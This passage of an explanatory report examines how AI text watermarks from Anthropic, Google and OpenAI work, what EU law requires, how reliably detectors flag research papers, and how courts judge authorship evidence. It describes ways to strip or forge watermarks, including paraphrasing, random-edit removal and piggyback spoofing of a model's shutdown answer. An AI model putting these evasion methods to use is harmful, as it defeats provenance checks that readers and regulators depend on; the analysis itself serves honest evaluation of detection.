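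The usual measure of freedom is entropy, which is zero when the next token is certain and rises as the probabilities spread over more tokens. If only one token in ten comes from an even choice between two and the rest are certain, the average entropy falls to a tenth of what it was, and z for 200 tokens drops from 7 to 0.7. Getting back to 7 would take 20,000 tokens, 100 times as much text. Aaronson proved that, in general, the number of tokens his test needs for a given level of confidence grows with 1 divided by the square of the average entropy.

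A better test can reduce the amount of text required. *Refined Detection for Gumbel Watermarking* (Lattimore, 2026) replaces Aaronson's score with one that gives more weight to values of r very close to 1. Lattimore proves that when the model always has one strong favourite and a single unlikely alternative with probability p, the required length grows roughly with 1/p instead of 1/p². But he also shows that a distortion-free watermark can't work without any entropy.

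Some parts of a research paper carry much less of a watermark than others because the model has less choice in how to write them. A model can phrase the motivation for an experiment in many ways, but after "stochastic gradient" it will almost always write "descent". A citation needs the right names, title and year. Aaronson gives the example of a list of the first 200 prime numbers, where the model can vary only the spacing and formatting. Proofs and code also contain long stretches that have to be exact, although Anthropic notes that comments within code can carry a watermark.

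Text that a model has memorised has the same problem. The marks that Kirchenbauer and colleagues missed were mostly in low-entropy passages, which typically contained near-copies of human writing. In one case, the model reproduced a footballer's quotation almost word for word, and the z-score was −1.13. An abstract in a field with standard phrases might likewise carry a weak mark even if a model wrote all of it.

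Dathathri and colleagues add that next-token entropy tends to be lower in larger or more advanced models, and that training on human feedback can reduce it further. If so, text from newer models may carry a weaker watermark per word. The mark also depends on the model's settings, because if the model always outputs its most probable token, there is no random choice for the watermark to influence.

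Repetition can cause the opposite error by making unmarked text look marked. Suppose a human author writes "language model" 100 times in a paper of 2,000 tokens, and "model" happens to be green after "language". If seeds depend only on the previous token, all 100 count as green when about 50 would by chance, which alone raises z by 2.2. The calculation wrongly treats the 100 repeats as independent evidence. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest counting each repeated sequence once, and Luan and colleagues do so in their test.

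*Claude now watermarks its text*, a post on the bioinformatics blog BLOPIG, points out that standard methods sections and citation lists are especially repetitive. The post calls for measuring false positive rates on scientific writing rather than web text. That would be a useful test, because a rate calculated from coin flips holds only if the checker has removed the repeats.

### Who can check for the mark

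If the key is secret, only the company that holds it can run the test or offer it as a service. A conference that wanted to check an unpublished paper would have to send it to the company and trust the answer. This would be awkward if the company's own researchers had written the paper.

If the company published the key, anyone could run the test, but authors could also keep changing a marked text until it passed as unmarked, or put the mark into text the model never wrote. Aaronson told AXRP that he would like a scheme with two keys, a private one to insert the mark and a public one to check for it, but didn't know how to make one.

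Fairoze, Garg and colleagues (2023) presented such a scheme later that year in *Publicly-Detectable Watermarking for Language Models*. It hides a digital signature in the text. Only the holder of the private key can produce a valid signature, but anyone can check it with the public key. The program generates text and discards attempts that don't encode the right part of the signature. It also adds redundancy to handle stretches where the model has few likely next words.

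However, a signature contains a lot of information, and text has little room for it. Luan and colleagues note that such schemes often need hundreds of tokens. *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?* (2026) reports research finding that a robust, unforgeable and publicly detectable mark is possible in principle but not yet practical.

Letting anyone test for a watermark doesn't necessarily stop forgery. *DHMark* (2026) therefore distinguishes public detection, where anyone can run the test, from public verifiability, where anyone can check the evidence but only an authorised party can create it. A conference would want public verifiability, because otherwise a rival could add a watermark to an honest author's paper.

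Luan and colleagues propose a compromise that keeps the key secret. An editor's software encrypts each short sequence of tokens before sending it to the company. The company applies its key to the encrypted sequences and returns the results with a proof that it used the key it had committed to in advance. The software then decrypts the results and counts the green tokens. The company never sees the paper and can't pass off a false result, though it can refuse to answer. The editor can keep the record, and someone else with the paper can check that record later without the company's help.

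### Marks that carry a message

Aaronson's scheme and SynthID-Text are zero-bit watermarks, which means they carry no information beyond being present or absent. A positive result suggests that a model using a particular key generated many of the words. It doesn't identify the user, and it identifies the model version only if each version has its own key.

A multi-bit watermark carries a message. A simple green-list scheme could divide a text's positions into groups, then favour green tokens in a group to write a 1 and red tokens to write a 0. *LLM Watermarking as Big Data Provenance* (Phan, Dang and colleagues, 2026) describes marks that could identify the provider, the user or the session. But a 20-bit message would split a 2,000-token paper into groups of about 100 tokens each, and the checker would have to read every group correctly.

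Giving each user a separate key avoids dividing the text, but the checker then has to try every key. If each test has a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000, trying 1,000 independent keys gives an unmarked paper about a 1% chance of matching at least one. With a million keys, it would match about ten on average. Keeping the overall false positive rate at 1 in 100,000 with a million keys would require a rate of about 1 in 100 billion for each test. In the green-list example, that would raise the threshold from 130 green tokens out of 200 to about 147.

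## What can the watermarks deployed in 2026 show about a research paper?

A positive watermark test is good evidence that a particular company's model chose many of the words in a passage. It doesn't show whether the model drafted the passage, translated it or heavily edited it. A negative test means little if the authors have reworked the text. Most readers can't run the test because the companies restrict their detectors.

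### What EU law requires

Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act requires companies that provide generative AI to mark the text it generates in a machine-readable way. The rule took effect on August 2, 2026 for new systems and on December 2 for those already on the market. Companies can follow the European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, which independent experts drafted and which came out on June 10. About 190 organisations have signed it, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026).

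For most media, the Code asks for at least two layers of marking, such as a watermark and signed metadata. Free-form text can't carry metadata, so a watermark alone is enough. According to a summary by the law firm Freshfields, *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026), passages under 200 tokens don't need a watermark. An abstract of about 150 words could go unmarked.

The Code's first draft also required companies to log or fingerprint their output "where necessary". A company could then check a suspicious passage by searching its logs or by comparing fingerprints, which are short codes computed from the text. In principle, either method could identify a proof or a list of citations, where a model has too little choice of words for a watermark. But logging would require companies to store everyone's drafts. The final Code makes both methods optional.

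Companies that sign must offer a detection tool, normally for free. They must give regulators, journalists, independent researchers and some other groups free access without volume limits. By February 2, 2027, companies must also make their detectors work together, for example through a shared service, so that nobody has to try each one in turn.

None of this requires authors to tell readers that a model wrote their paper. A separate rule requires publishers to label AI-generated text on matters of public interest, but according to CEPA, a think tank, the rule exempts text that has had genuine human review or editorial control. Most researchers would say they had reviewed their own paper, so they could claim this exemption.

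### Who marks text, and who can check it

Claude's watermark is a version of SynthID-Text. Anthropic applies it worldwide, and users can't turn it off. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists 19 models that carry it, from Fable 5.2 back to Opus 3. On six of the older models, the watermark may be unreliable if someone changes settings such as temperature, which controls how often a model picks less likely words. Researchers who build their own agents often change those settings.

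Anthropic's detector is in private preview. Regulators, law enforcement, media, fact-checkers, independent researchers, educational organisations and EU civil society groups can apply to use it, as can some companies that need to check their own Claude output. A university would presumably qualify, but it is less clear whether volunteers who run a workshop or moderate a forum would.

Google has watermarked text from Gemini's consumer products since 2024 and has released the SynthID-Text code but not its secret keys. In September 2026, Nemecek and colleagues wrote that no public tool could test any of the deployed systems.

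OpenAI had built a text watermark by 2024 but chose not to release it. It worried that even a low false positive rate would produce many false accusations at its scale, and that the burden would fall disproportionately on non-native speakers. On October 5, 2026, it announced a new watermark, textGrain. Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* that OpenAI would mark eligible ChatGPT and Codex text in the EU within weeks, while API customers anywhere could turn the mark on for selected models. Only researchers and expert organisations that OpenAI approves can use the detector.

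This regional policy matters for AI safety research because much of it comes from the San Francisco Bay Area and London. A researcher in Berkeley who drafts a paper in ChatGPT gets unmarked text by default, while a colleague in Paris using the same model may get marked text.

Meta has signed the Code and, according to InfoQ (2026), attaches signed metadata to media files, but neither fact shows that text from its models carries a watermark. Readers also can't assume that text from xAI, Mistral or the Chinese laboratories carries one. China requires visible labels on AI-generated content, but an author can omit the label when copying the text into a paper.

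Scott Aaronson, whose 2022 proposal led to these watermarks, told EUobserver on December 2 that he was "gratified" to see the law pass but "disappointed" that the public had no effective detection tools (Byrne, 2026, *Despite the EU AI Act’s watermarking rule, AI firms struggle*).

Outsiders can't check the companies' assurances about their watermarks either. For example, Anthropic says that its mark contains nothing about the user. But Nemecek and colleagues point out that no outside test could rule out that a company uses a separate key for each customer, which would let it identify the user. There is no evidence that any company does this, but the possibility could concern the many LessWrong authors who write under pseudonyms.

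### How well the marks survive

OpenAI tested textGrain at a target false positive rate of 1%. The detector found the watermark in about 80% of 200-token passages on psychology and about 95% of 400-token passages. It did substantially worse on mathematics. Changing 25% of the words reduced the detection rate to 17%.

Nemecek and colleagues tested the public version of SynthID-Text on two small open-weight models. At the same false positive rate, they found the watermark in 39% of 200-token prose passages from each model, and in 56% and 59% of 400-token passages. On code, detection was barely better than chance. Many of the programs were very short, and 25% to 31% were identical with and without the watermark.

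Those results come from a simple test that averages the tokens' scores. Gemini and Claude may use different settings and a better detector. The mark is also much easier to detect in longer passages. *Are AI Watermarks Valid?* (Dao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used a similar test on passages of about 1,000 tokens and found the mark in 97.8% of them, though its choice of models may also explain some of the difference.

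Paraphrasing can remove much of a watermark without changing what a text says. In *WoE Wrote It?*, te Lintelo, Wu and Picek (2026) tested an experimental watermark that they had trained into the weights of open models. When another model reworded the marked texts, staying fairly close to their original meaning, the true positive rate fell from 95.3% to 34.9% for one model and from 91.6% to 57.0% for another. No company uses this watermark, so the figures may not apply to Claude or ChatGPT. However, Nemecek and colleagues cite earlier studies that found the same weakness in the kind of watermark companies do use. Those studies also found that translation removes such watermarks.

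The table shows what such rates mean for a reader who initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the marked model wrote a passage. It assumes that the actual false positive rate is 1%.

| Watermark and text | Marked passages found | Probability after a positive | Probability after a negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| textGrain, psychology, 400 tokens | 95% | 99% | 5% |
| textGrain, psychology, 200 tokens | 80% | 99% | 17% |
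| Experimental mark, paraphrased, second model | 57.0% | 98% | 30% |
| Public SynthID-Text, prose, 200 tokens | 39% | 97.5% | 38% |
| Experimental mark, paraphrased, first model | 34.9% | 97% | 40% |
| textGrain, 25% of words changed | 17% | 94% | 46% |

Editing hardly weakens a positive result, because few unmarked passages test positive, but it makes a negative result almost useless as evidence. If a quarter of the words have changed, a negative result lowers the probability that the passage was originally watermarked only from 50% to 46%.

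Mixing marked text with human writing also weakens the signal, because the unmarked tokens add only noise to the score. In the idealised example of Aaronson's scheme from the previous section, 200 marked tokens scored about 7 standard deviations above chance. If an author puts them in the middle of 600 unmarked words, or roughly 800 tokens, the score for the whole passage falls to about 3.2.

A checker can avoid this by testing a paper in pieces, but each extra test adds another chance of a false positive. If the checker tests 25 independent passages with a 1% false positive rate for each, a paper with no watermarked text has about a 22% chance of at least one positive. A venue that tests papers this way needs a stricter threshold for each passage.

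### When the false positive rate is wrong

The 1% false positive rate in these calculations may be too low. The usual formula gives a watermark's average rate over all possible keys, but a company applies the same key to a great deal of text. Dao and colleagues give the example of a scheme in which 90% of keys never flag human text and the other 10% flag a tenth of it. The average is 1%, but a company using one of the bad keys would wrongly flag a tenth of human text.

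Real keys vary less than that. Dao and colleagues tried 1,000 keys for each text watermark on a range of unmarked texts. Each key should have flagged 1% of the texts, and they counted it as bad if it flagged more than 1.5%. For their reconstruction of textGrain, at most 4.5% of keys were bad on any type of text, though some flagged more than twice the expected 1%. The simple SynthID-Text test did about as well.

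SynthID-Text also has a more sophisticated detector, which Dao and colleagues suspect is the one in use. It has no formula for its false positive rate, so its threshold has to be set using a sample of unmarked text. When Dao and colleagues set it on ordinary web pages, the detector worked well on other pages from the same collection. On Python code, every key did badly, and the average key flagged more than a third of the unmarked programs. At that rate, even if the detector caught every marked program, a flag would raise a 50% suspicion that a program was marked to only about 75%.

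This is a reason to remove code listings from an alignment paper before testing it, and to ask what kind of text the company used to set its threshold. A threshold set using web pages may be poorly suited to pages of equations and citations. Companies haven't disclosed how they calibrate their detectors, so these results don't establish that Claude's or Gemini's detector makes the same mistakes.

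When a formula is available, a stricter threshold solves most of the problem. To keep the overall false-positive rate at 1%, Dao and colleagues recommend flagging only results that, according to the formula, should occur in 0.0025% of unmarked texts. With this threshold, no key was bad on any text they tried. On long passages, the reconstructed textGrain detector still found 99.9% of the marks, and the simple SynthID-Text test found 93.4%. The stricter threshold reduces detection more on short passages.

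### Edited, translated and forged text

A genuine mark can appear in text that a person wrote. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warns that press officers who use Claude to clean up, translate or format their own drafts could put an AI signature on them. Stan's *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks* (2026) notes that the Act exempts text that a model only proofread.

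Anthropic says that if Claude corrects only grammar and punctuation, the watermark can appear only in the corrections, which may be too few for a test to detect it. Claude's translations are watermarked throughout because Claude chooses every word. A watermark test, like a detector, would therefore probably flag a paper that Claude translated from Korean, but not one in which it only corrected the punctuation.

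The same process makes it easy to frame someone. A forger could make an author's essay look machine-written by having Claude reword it, then circulating the new version as the author's own. The watermark would be real, and the forger wouldn't need the key to produce it. The author's best defence would be a dated copy of the original.

A more technical forger could try to work out which words the key favours and write text that uses them, though SynthID-Text's four-token contexts make this difficult. A study for the European Commission (May 2026) counts how hard a watermark is to learn and forge as part of its reliability.

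In piggyback spoofing, an attacker takes text that a model wrote and changes a few important words. *Tracing Provenance and Detecting Tampering with Complementary LLM Watermarks* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that this attack exploits a watermark's robustness, since a mark that survives light editing also survives small malicious edits. Suppose a safety researcher posts a chatbot's answer to a question about being shut down, and the answer includes "I would not resist." Someone could delete the word "not" and repost the answer as evidence of a dangerous model, and the watermark would still connect the text to the model.

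Feng and colleagues propose putting two watermarks in the same text, one that survives small edits and one that small edits break. If a text has the first but not the second, someone has probably changed it. In their tests, this scheme's detection rate for tampering was more than 66 percentage points higher than that of the best single watermark. The scheme is still a research proposal, and a Claude watermark by itself doesn't show that Claude's words are unaltered.

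### Could any watermark survive a determined author?

Zhang and colleagues have shown that, under certain assumptions, an attacker can remove any watermark without making the text worse. The attacker doesn't need the key or any knowledge of how the watermark works. The attacker makes a small random change to the marked text, keeps it only if the text is still as good, and repeats. After enough rounds, the text is close to a random pick from all the equally good texts and has almost no connection to the one the model wrote. A watermark test with a low false positive rate flags few texts written without the key, so it will rarely flag this one.

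The argument assumes that the attacker can judge quality and make changes that often preserve it. It also assumes that a series of such changes can lead from one good text to most others. If good texts came in isolated clusters, the attacker might never get far from the original.

In a research paper, the judge has to notice when rewording changes a technical claim, which may require an expert. But the passages hardest to reword safely, such as proofs and definitions, carry little of the watermark. Most of it is in the introduction and discussion, which an author can rephrase much more freely. The assumptions are therefore most plausible for the parts where the watermark is strongest.

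Removal may take a great many rounds, so the proof doesn't show that it is easy. After Anthropic's announcement, a tool that claimed to remove Claude's watermark received more than 10,000 stars on GitHub within a week, but Nemecek and colleagues found no published evidence that it worked. The paraphrasing results are more relevant to most authors, because a single rewrite by another model takes little effort and often removes enough of the watermark to avoid detection.

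### Open-weight models and older text

An author who runs an open-weight model on their own computer controls the sampler, so they can leave these watermarks out instead of rewriting the text to remove them.

A developer can instead build a watermark into the model's weights before release. Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi (*OpenStamp*, 2026) did this by changing a model's final layer, and detected at least 99% of the marks at a false positive rate of 1%. But the developer has to keep the original weights secret, so the method can't help with models that are already public. People also often retrain or compress open models, and Bakshi and colleagues cite a 2025 study that found no existing mark reliably survived such changes.

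Many people use open-weight models through a hosting company, which can add its own watermark. Hof (2026), in *AI watermarking has a decentralisation problem*, imagines a hundred companies hosting the same DeepSeek model, each with its own key, so that a reader would have to query a hundred detectors. The Code's 2027 deadline addresses this inconvenience, but a shared service would still need a stricter detection threshold because it tries many keys.

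A watermark can also pass from one model to another trained on its output. When te Lintelo and colleagues trained an ordinary model on the output of their two watermarked models, their tests flagged 79% and 81% of the new model's texts. It is unknown whether Claude's watermark would pass on in this way. If it did, text written by a competitor's model could be misattributed to Claude, as already happens with writing style.

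Claude's watermark also can't help with papers and posts from before August 2026. Anthropic has added watermarks to older models, but that doesn't mark the text they had already written. For these earlier papers and posts, a reader has only detectors, stylometry and whatever records the authors kept.

### Testing one alignment paper

Suppose three authors write a paper about whether models hide their reasoning. Claude Opus 5.5 drafts the introduction and discussion. An open-weight model on the lab's own server writes the methods section, and one author writes the results by hand. The authors rework the introduction heavily but barely touch the discussion. An appendix reprints 20 long answers that Claude gave during the experiments.

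An eligible researcher runs Anthropic's detector on each part. These are the likely results:

| Part of the paper | Who chose most of the words | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Introduction | Claude, then the authors | Uncertain, quite possibly negative |
| Methods | Open-weight model | Negative |
| Results | One author | Negative |
| Discussion | Claude | Positive |
| Appendix | Claude, as experimental data | Positive |

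The positive result for the discussion section is strong evidence that Claude chose many of its words. The result would be the same if an author had written the discussion in French and asked Claude to translate it. It also doesn't show who thought of the argument or checked it.

Alignment papers often quote models at length as data. An appendix of watermarked model output would test positive even if the paper's authors wrote all their own prose, so anyone who tests a paper should remove the quotations first.

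The methods and results sections both test negative, although a model wrote the methods and a person wrote the results. OpenAI's detector wouldn't distinguish them either, because it detects only OpenAI's watermark. Even if every company's detector returned a negative result, a model could still have written the methods section.

Someone without access to a detector can't learn anything from the watermark. To judge how likely it is that a model wrote the discussion, that reader has to rely on other evidence, such as a Pangram score, the authors' disclosure and how common machine writing is in the field. If the authors say their paper passed a watermark test, the reader needs to know which company's detector they used, on which passages and at what threshold. If the authors dispute a positive result, they have to ask Anthropic to check its own test, because nobody else has the key.

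## How do courts judge whether authorship evidence is reliable?

Judges in the United States who rule on authorship evidence mainly ask whether anyone has tested the expert's method, how often it errs, and whether the expert applied it properly to the texts in the case. Few methods do well on all three, so several judges have let a linguist show the jury how two texts resemble each other but not say who wrote them.

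Such a ruling concerns only admissibility, which is whether the court hears the evidence. If the judge admits it, the jury still decides how much weight it deserves.

### The rules for expert evidence

For decades, American federal courts admitted scientific evidence only if the relevant scientific community generally accepted the method. This test came from *Frye v. United States* (1923), a case about an early lie detector. In *United States v. Clifford* (1982), a federal court in Pennsylvania rejected an early computational analysis of authorship as not advanced enough, though an appeals court later let the jury consider similarities between the documents.

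The Supreme Court replaced this test for federal courts in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993). Selznick (2024), in *Forensic Linguistics*, lists the five factors that a judge now considers:

- whether the method is testable and someone has tested it
- whether it has gone through peer review and publication
- its known or potential error rate
- whether there are standards for using it, and whether people keep to them
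- whether the relevant scientific community widely accepts it.

General acceptance is now one of five factors, so a judge can admit a new method with a low error rate and exclude a familiar one that nobody has tested.

*Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999) extended the judge's duty to every kind of expert, including those who rely on experience. The five factors are optional for these experts, since a property valuer, for example, would not be expected to publish a methodology for peer review. The Supreme Court gave the example of a perfume tester who can distinguish 140 odours at a sniff, where a judge could ask whether others in the field would accept the way the tester prepared.

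Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence turns these decisions into a general test. The expert's knowledge must help the judge or jury, and the testimony must rest on sufficient facts and on reliable methods, reliably applied. An amendment effective December 1, 2023 clarified that the side offering the expert must show that the testimony more likely than not meets these requirements. The amended rule also requires the opinion itself to reflect a reliable application of the method. The committee behind the amendment was responding to judges who had wrongly left it to the jury to decide whether testimony met the requirements.

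Most states have a standard like *Daubert*, but Illinois, New York, Pennsylvania and Washington still use *Frye*.

England and Wales have no statutory equivalent of a *Daubert* hearing. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, proposed a new admissibility test in 2011, but the government rejected the bill and only some of the proposals entered the rules of criminal procedure. According to Grant (2022), in *The Idea of Progress in Forensic Authorship Analysis*, a criminal court must be satisfied that the evidence has a sufficiently reliable scientific basis, and may consider the method's validity and precision and how safe the expert's inference is. The expert's duty to the court overrides any duty to the side paying them, and an expert who breaches it can be prosecuted for contempt.

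### What judges have let experts say

In *United States v. Van Wyk*, Bassler (2000) had to decide whether an FBI agent could testify that Roy Van Wyk had written a set of threatening letters. The agent, James Fitzgerald, had earlier compared the Unabomber's manifesto with Theodore Kaczynski's letters. But the government couldn't give an error rate for his method, say how much writing it needed or point to any meaningful peer review. No recognised standard existed for certifying such experts. Bassler therefore barred Fitzgerald from naming the author, but let him point out similarities and peculiarities in the documents and say how common each was in his experience.

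Chaski (2013), in *Best Practices and Admissibility of Forensic Author Identification*, objects that nobody had checked whether Fitzgerald could reliably judge from experience how common a feature is. For example, he treated the spelling "don;t", with a semicolon, as a unique marker, but she explains it as the typical novice's error of not pressing the shift key on a typewriter. The defence called no linguist of its own, so Bassler had no expert criticism of the method to consider.

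Ten years later, in *U.S. v. Zajac*, Waddoups (2010) held a four-day hearing on the same agent's analysis of three texts. According to Chaski, the hearing led to the same compromise.

That year, the judge in *United States v. Fresenius* excluded testimony from a professor of computational linguistics, despite his impressive credentials. The professor had used word counts and sophisticated statistics to work out who wrote some medical records. He maintained that his method was 100% accurate, but he could offer no error rate or verification.

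Other courts have been more permissive, as these examples from Selznick and Chaski show.

| Decision | Method | What the expert could tell the court |
|---|---|---|
| *Van Wyk*, federal, 2000 | Reading for markers of style | Similarities, and how common they were in his experience |
| *Fresenius*, federal, 2010 | Computational | Nothing |
| *Coleman*, Illinois, 2014 | Reading for markers of style | Similarities, with a second linguist pointing out differences |
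| *In re Masters*, California, 2019 | Reading for markers of style | A prisoner more likely than not did not write incriminating documents |
| *Kleiman v. Wright*, federal, 2020 | Reading for markers of style | The disputed and known documents likely had the same author |

These rulings depend only loosely on the quality of the evidence. The Texas judge excluded a computational method because it had no error rate, while other judges admitted readings of style that also had none. The rulings also depend heavily on whether the other side brings an expert. Judges admitted Chaski's computational method without restrictions in three trials between 1998 and 2008, but no opposing expert testified in any of them. Published opinions are an incomplete record. Selznick's survey suggests that courts usually admit some authorship testimony, but Chaski lists trial courts in California and New York that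 excluded it.

A court can also admit a method that doesn't work. Grant recounts the history of CUSUM, a technique that typically plots sentence length alongside the number of two- and three-letter words in each sentence. If the two lines diverged, someone else had supposedly written part of the text. In 1991 the technique helped convince the Court of Appeal in London that a man's conviction was wrongful. Five studies published between 1992 and 1994 then found serious faults in it. Because of CUSUM, English prosecutors had official guidance by 1998 to treat all linguistic evidence of authorship as unreliable. The guidance was not narrowed to CUSUM until the preparations for a 2005 prosecution.

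### Reading for markers or counting them

The methods in these cases come from two traditions. A stylistic analyst reads the texts closely and picks out markers that seem distinctive, so the markers change from case to case. A stylometric analyst tries to establish in advance which features distinguish authors in general, then measures those features, usually by computer.

Selznick illustrates the first approach with a ransom note from the kidnapping of Charles Lindbergh's baby. The writer capitalised "Mony", spelled "anything" as "anyding", wrote "gut" for "good" and put the dollar sign after the amount. These are signs of a German speaker, and they counted heavily against Bruno Hauptmann, a German immigrant. But the writer also spelled "indication" and "signature" correctly while getting "where" and "money" wrong, and used English word order in a fairly complex sentence. Another linguist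 might conclude that someone was faking the errors. Selznick would not find it strange if each side had hired an expert and the two had reached opposite, tentative conclusions from this one note. (There were 13 notes in all, which would have allowed a more reliable analysis.)

Chaski argues that this problem is built into the stylistic approach. An analyst who can choose the markers and decide afterwards which ones matter can always find support for either answer. She cites a case described by the linguist Edward Finegan, in which five linguists gave opinions on a disputed text and each supported the side that had hired them. She wants researchers to test methods outside any lawsuit, on messy, unedited texts whose authors they know for certain.

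She did this for her own method, which counts types of phrase and punctuation at the edges of phrases, and measures average word length. She took 69 texts by ten students, about 2,000 words from each student. For each of the 45 possible pairs of students, a statistical program decided which of the two had written each text. The program was right 95% of the time on average, an error rate of 5%.

That figure probably overstates how accurate the method would be on new writers, because Chaski added features and adjusted settings over four experiments on the same ten students, raising accuracy from 79.8% to 95%. It also doesn't reflect how widely accuracy varied between pairs of students. The program separated many pairs perfectly but was right only 70% of the time for one pair, misassigning 6 of their 20 texts. It couldn't analyse another pair at all.

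Chaski also ran a blind test of whether common stylistic markers could identify which of four women of similar age had written a questioned document. She reports that the combined markers were about 52% accurate. This is poor, but it can't fairly be compared with 95%, because guessing would be right 25% of the time with four candidates and 50% with two. Chaski also tested the markers separately and combined the results later, whereas defenders of the approach say that a person's style lies in the combination, and she had developed a rival method herself. The result is still some evidence against trusting an expert's list of similarities, particularly because she says that proponents of the stylistic-marker approach had never measured its error rate.

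Selznick thinks computational analysis is science and should be judged by the *Daubert* factors, while stylistic analysis is "other specialized knowledge", like a fraud examiner's, and should be judged by the looser test from *Kumho Tire*. This seems to reward experts for not testing their methods. The expert in *In re Masters* testified without a *Frye* hearing after the side that called him argued that his method wasn't scientific. Selznick's evidence that stylistic analysis is reliable is also partly that courts have admitted it before, and she acknowledges that there seem to be no studies comparing stylistic experts with laypeople. She cites two rulings to support leaving some doubts about an expert's reasoning to cross-examination, but both predate the 2023 amendment, which makes that approach harder to justify.

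In the law review article *Who Wrote This?*, Ainsworth and Juola (2019) argue that, of the *Daubert* factors, testing and error rates best guarantee reliability. They think authorship attribution could be a model for other forensic fields because its researchers test methods openly. Their main example is PAN, a series of competitions in which teams try to attribute the same texts and can compare their results.

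Grant agrees that testing is necessary but thinks a court also needs to understand how the expert reached a conclusion in the particular case. In *PS v. LP*, a 2013 English case about a disputed will, the judge disregarded a heavily computational analysis, partly because nobody could explain its result. An explanation can't replace testing either, since a jury could easily follow a CUSUM chart. Grant suggests using a stylistic analysis to explain how one author's writing differs from another's, and a tested computational method to check it. If the results conflicted, the lawyers would probably not offer the evidence at all.

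### Keeping the story from the analyst

Grant judges progress in the field by whether analysts guard against bias, validate their methods, and present the strength of the evidence logically. He finds the field lacking in all three, and uses one of his own cases as an example.

In August 2004 the London police telephoned Grant about a suspect named Dhiren Barot. They said they had arrested a high-value terrorist and would have to release him in forty hours unless they could prove he had written a certain document. Grant rushed to Scotland Yard with a small team. He now believes he had compromised the analysis before it began, because he knew what answer the police wanted and what might happen if he didn't provide it, and he had no planned procedure for choosing markers.

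Contextual bias is the effect of background information on an expert's judgement. In an experiment by Itiel Dror and colleagues, fingerprint examiners re-examined prints from their own past cases, this time with a story about where the prints came from. They contradicted their earlier conclusions in two-thirds of the cases. The examiners were experienced and had no reason to be dishonest, so integrity alone isn't much protection against this bias.

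Fingerprint examiners can work without knowing the facts of a case, but authorship analysts often learn them from the disputed text itself. Grant's solution is to divide the work between two people. A case manager talks to the client and decides whether the texts are suitable. A case analyst, who ideally doesn't know which side is paying, first sees only texts whose authors are known. The analyst lists the features that distinguish those authors, and nobody may change the list afterwards. If there is enough material, the manager can hold back some known texts and test whether the analyst attributes them correctly. The analyst sees the disputed text only after these steps.

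Grant had used this arrangement in about twenty cases by 2022. It prevents the analyst from finding a peculiarity in the disputed text and then searching the suspect's writing for it. Computational work needs the same protection because a person still chooses the features, the comparison texts and the algorithm.

### Testing on texts like the disputed one

Validation means showing that a method gives correct answers when the true author is known. It is only indirect evidence about a disputed text, so the test material has to resemble the material in the case. Geoffrey Morrison found that a system for comparing voices performed markedly worse on recordings like those in a real case than it had in its original validation, so the figures given to the court had overstated the strength of the evidence.

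Disputed texts are often too short for standard authorship methods, which perform poorly below about 500 words. The threatening and criminal texts that Germany's federal police examined between 2002 and 2005 averaged 248 words. Differences in genre, such as between a researcher's forum posts and papers, can also mislead an analyst.

The error rate also depends on who the candidates are. In Chaski's study, the program was wrong 5% of the time on average but 30% of the time for the hardest pair of students, so the average would have badly misled a court deciding between those two. Grant and Kevin Baker describe a related dilemma. A test on very different writers may show only that a method can tell Dickens from Shakespeare, which is little evidence that it can tell two colleagues apart. A test on very similar writers is more demanding, but its results may not apply to anyone else.

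Grant recommends that researchers first test the method on a large general collection, and that the analyst then check that it can separate the actual candidates, using their known writing in a relevant genre. If it can't, the analyst should not use it. This is why he rejects Ainsworth and Juola's view of the PAN competitions as a model. The competitions don't use texts like those in criminal cases, do little about contextual bias, and reward right answers rather than accurate statements of how strong the evidence is. He thinks the organisers could fix all of these problems.

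By this standard, none of the error rates in this section would apply to the 250-word abstract of an alignment paper by three co-authors. An analyst would need to test the method on abstracts that each co-author wrote alone, if any exist.

Joint authorship has already undermined an analysis used in a legal challenge. In 2014 an arbitration tribunal in The Hague ordered Russia to pay $50 billion to former owners of the oil company Yukos. Russia challenged the award, relying partly on an analysis by Chaski, who concluded that the tribunal's assistant, Martin Valasek, had written more than half of the award's sections. Two linguists, including Grant, whose account this is, objected that she had assumed a single author for each section, when several people usually draft and revise a legal judgment.

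The Hague Court of Appeal agreed in 2020 that this assumption was not always valid, but it was willing to assume that Valasek had done some of the drafting. It decided the issue on the ground that the arbitrators had chosen to take responsibility for his drafts, whether or not they had amended them. Even a perfect analysis of who chose the words would not have settled the case, because the legal question was who took responsibility for the decision.

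### Stating the strength of the evidence

Suppose an expert finds a combination of writing habits in an anonymous post and in 80% of a suspect's known posts. The post is consistent with the suspect's style, but a court also needs to know how common the combination is among comparable writers. If 40% of their posts have it, the evidence is only twice as probable if the suspect wrote the post as if someone else did. If 0.8% of their posts have it, the evidence is 100 times as probable.

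These are likelihood ratios, like the one for a detector's flag. Grant argues that even when experts can't put numbers on the ratio, they should consider both how consistent a feature is with the suspect's writing and how rare it is in other people's. An expert who only declares a match leaves out how rare the feature is.

A likelihood ratio also keeps the expert's job separate from the court's. As with a detector's flag, the probability of authorship depends partly on the odds before the evidence is considered. A ratio of 100 makes the suspect about 92% likely to be the author if ten people were equally likely to have written the post, but only about 9% likely if a thousand were. The number of possible authors depends on matters such as who had access to an account or knew certain facts, and a linguist has no special expertise in these. Grant adds that an expert who declares a 90% chance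 of a match is still doing most of the jury's job.

The compromise in *Van Wyk* comes close to this division of labour. Fitzgerald could describe the similarities and how rare they were, and the jury had to decide who wrote the letters. The weakness was that he judged their rarity from memory rather than data. The testimony in *In re Masters* and *Kleiman* went further, because an expert can't say who "more likely than not" wrote a text without assuming something about the other evidence.

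Studies have found that judges, and even forensic scientists, understand likelihood ratios poorly. In experiments with students acting as jurors, strong evidence changed their minds less than it should have. Weak evidence of guilt sometimes made them think the defendant less likely to be guilty, although this happened less often when they saw the ratio as a number rather than in words.

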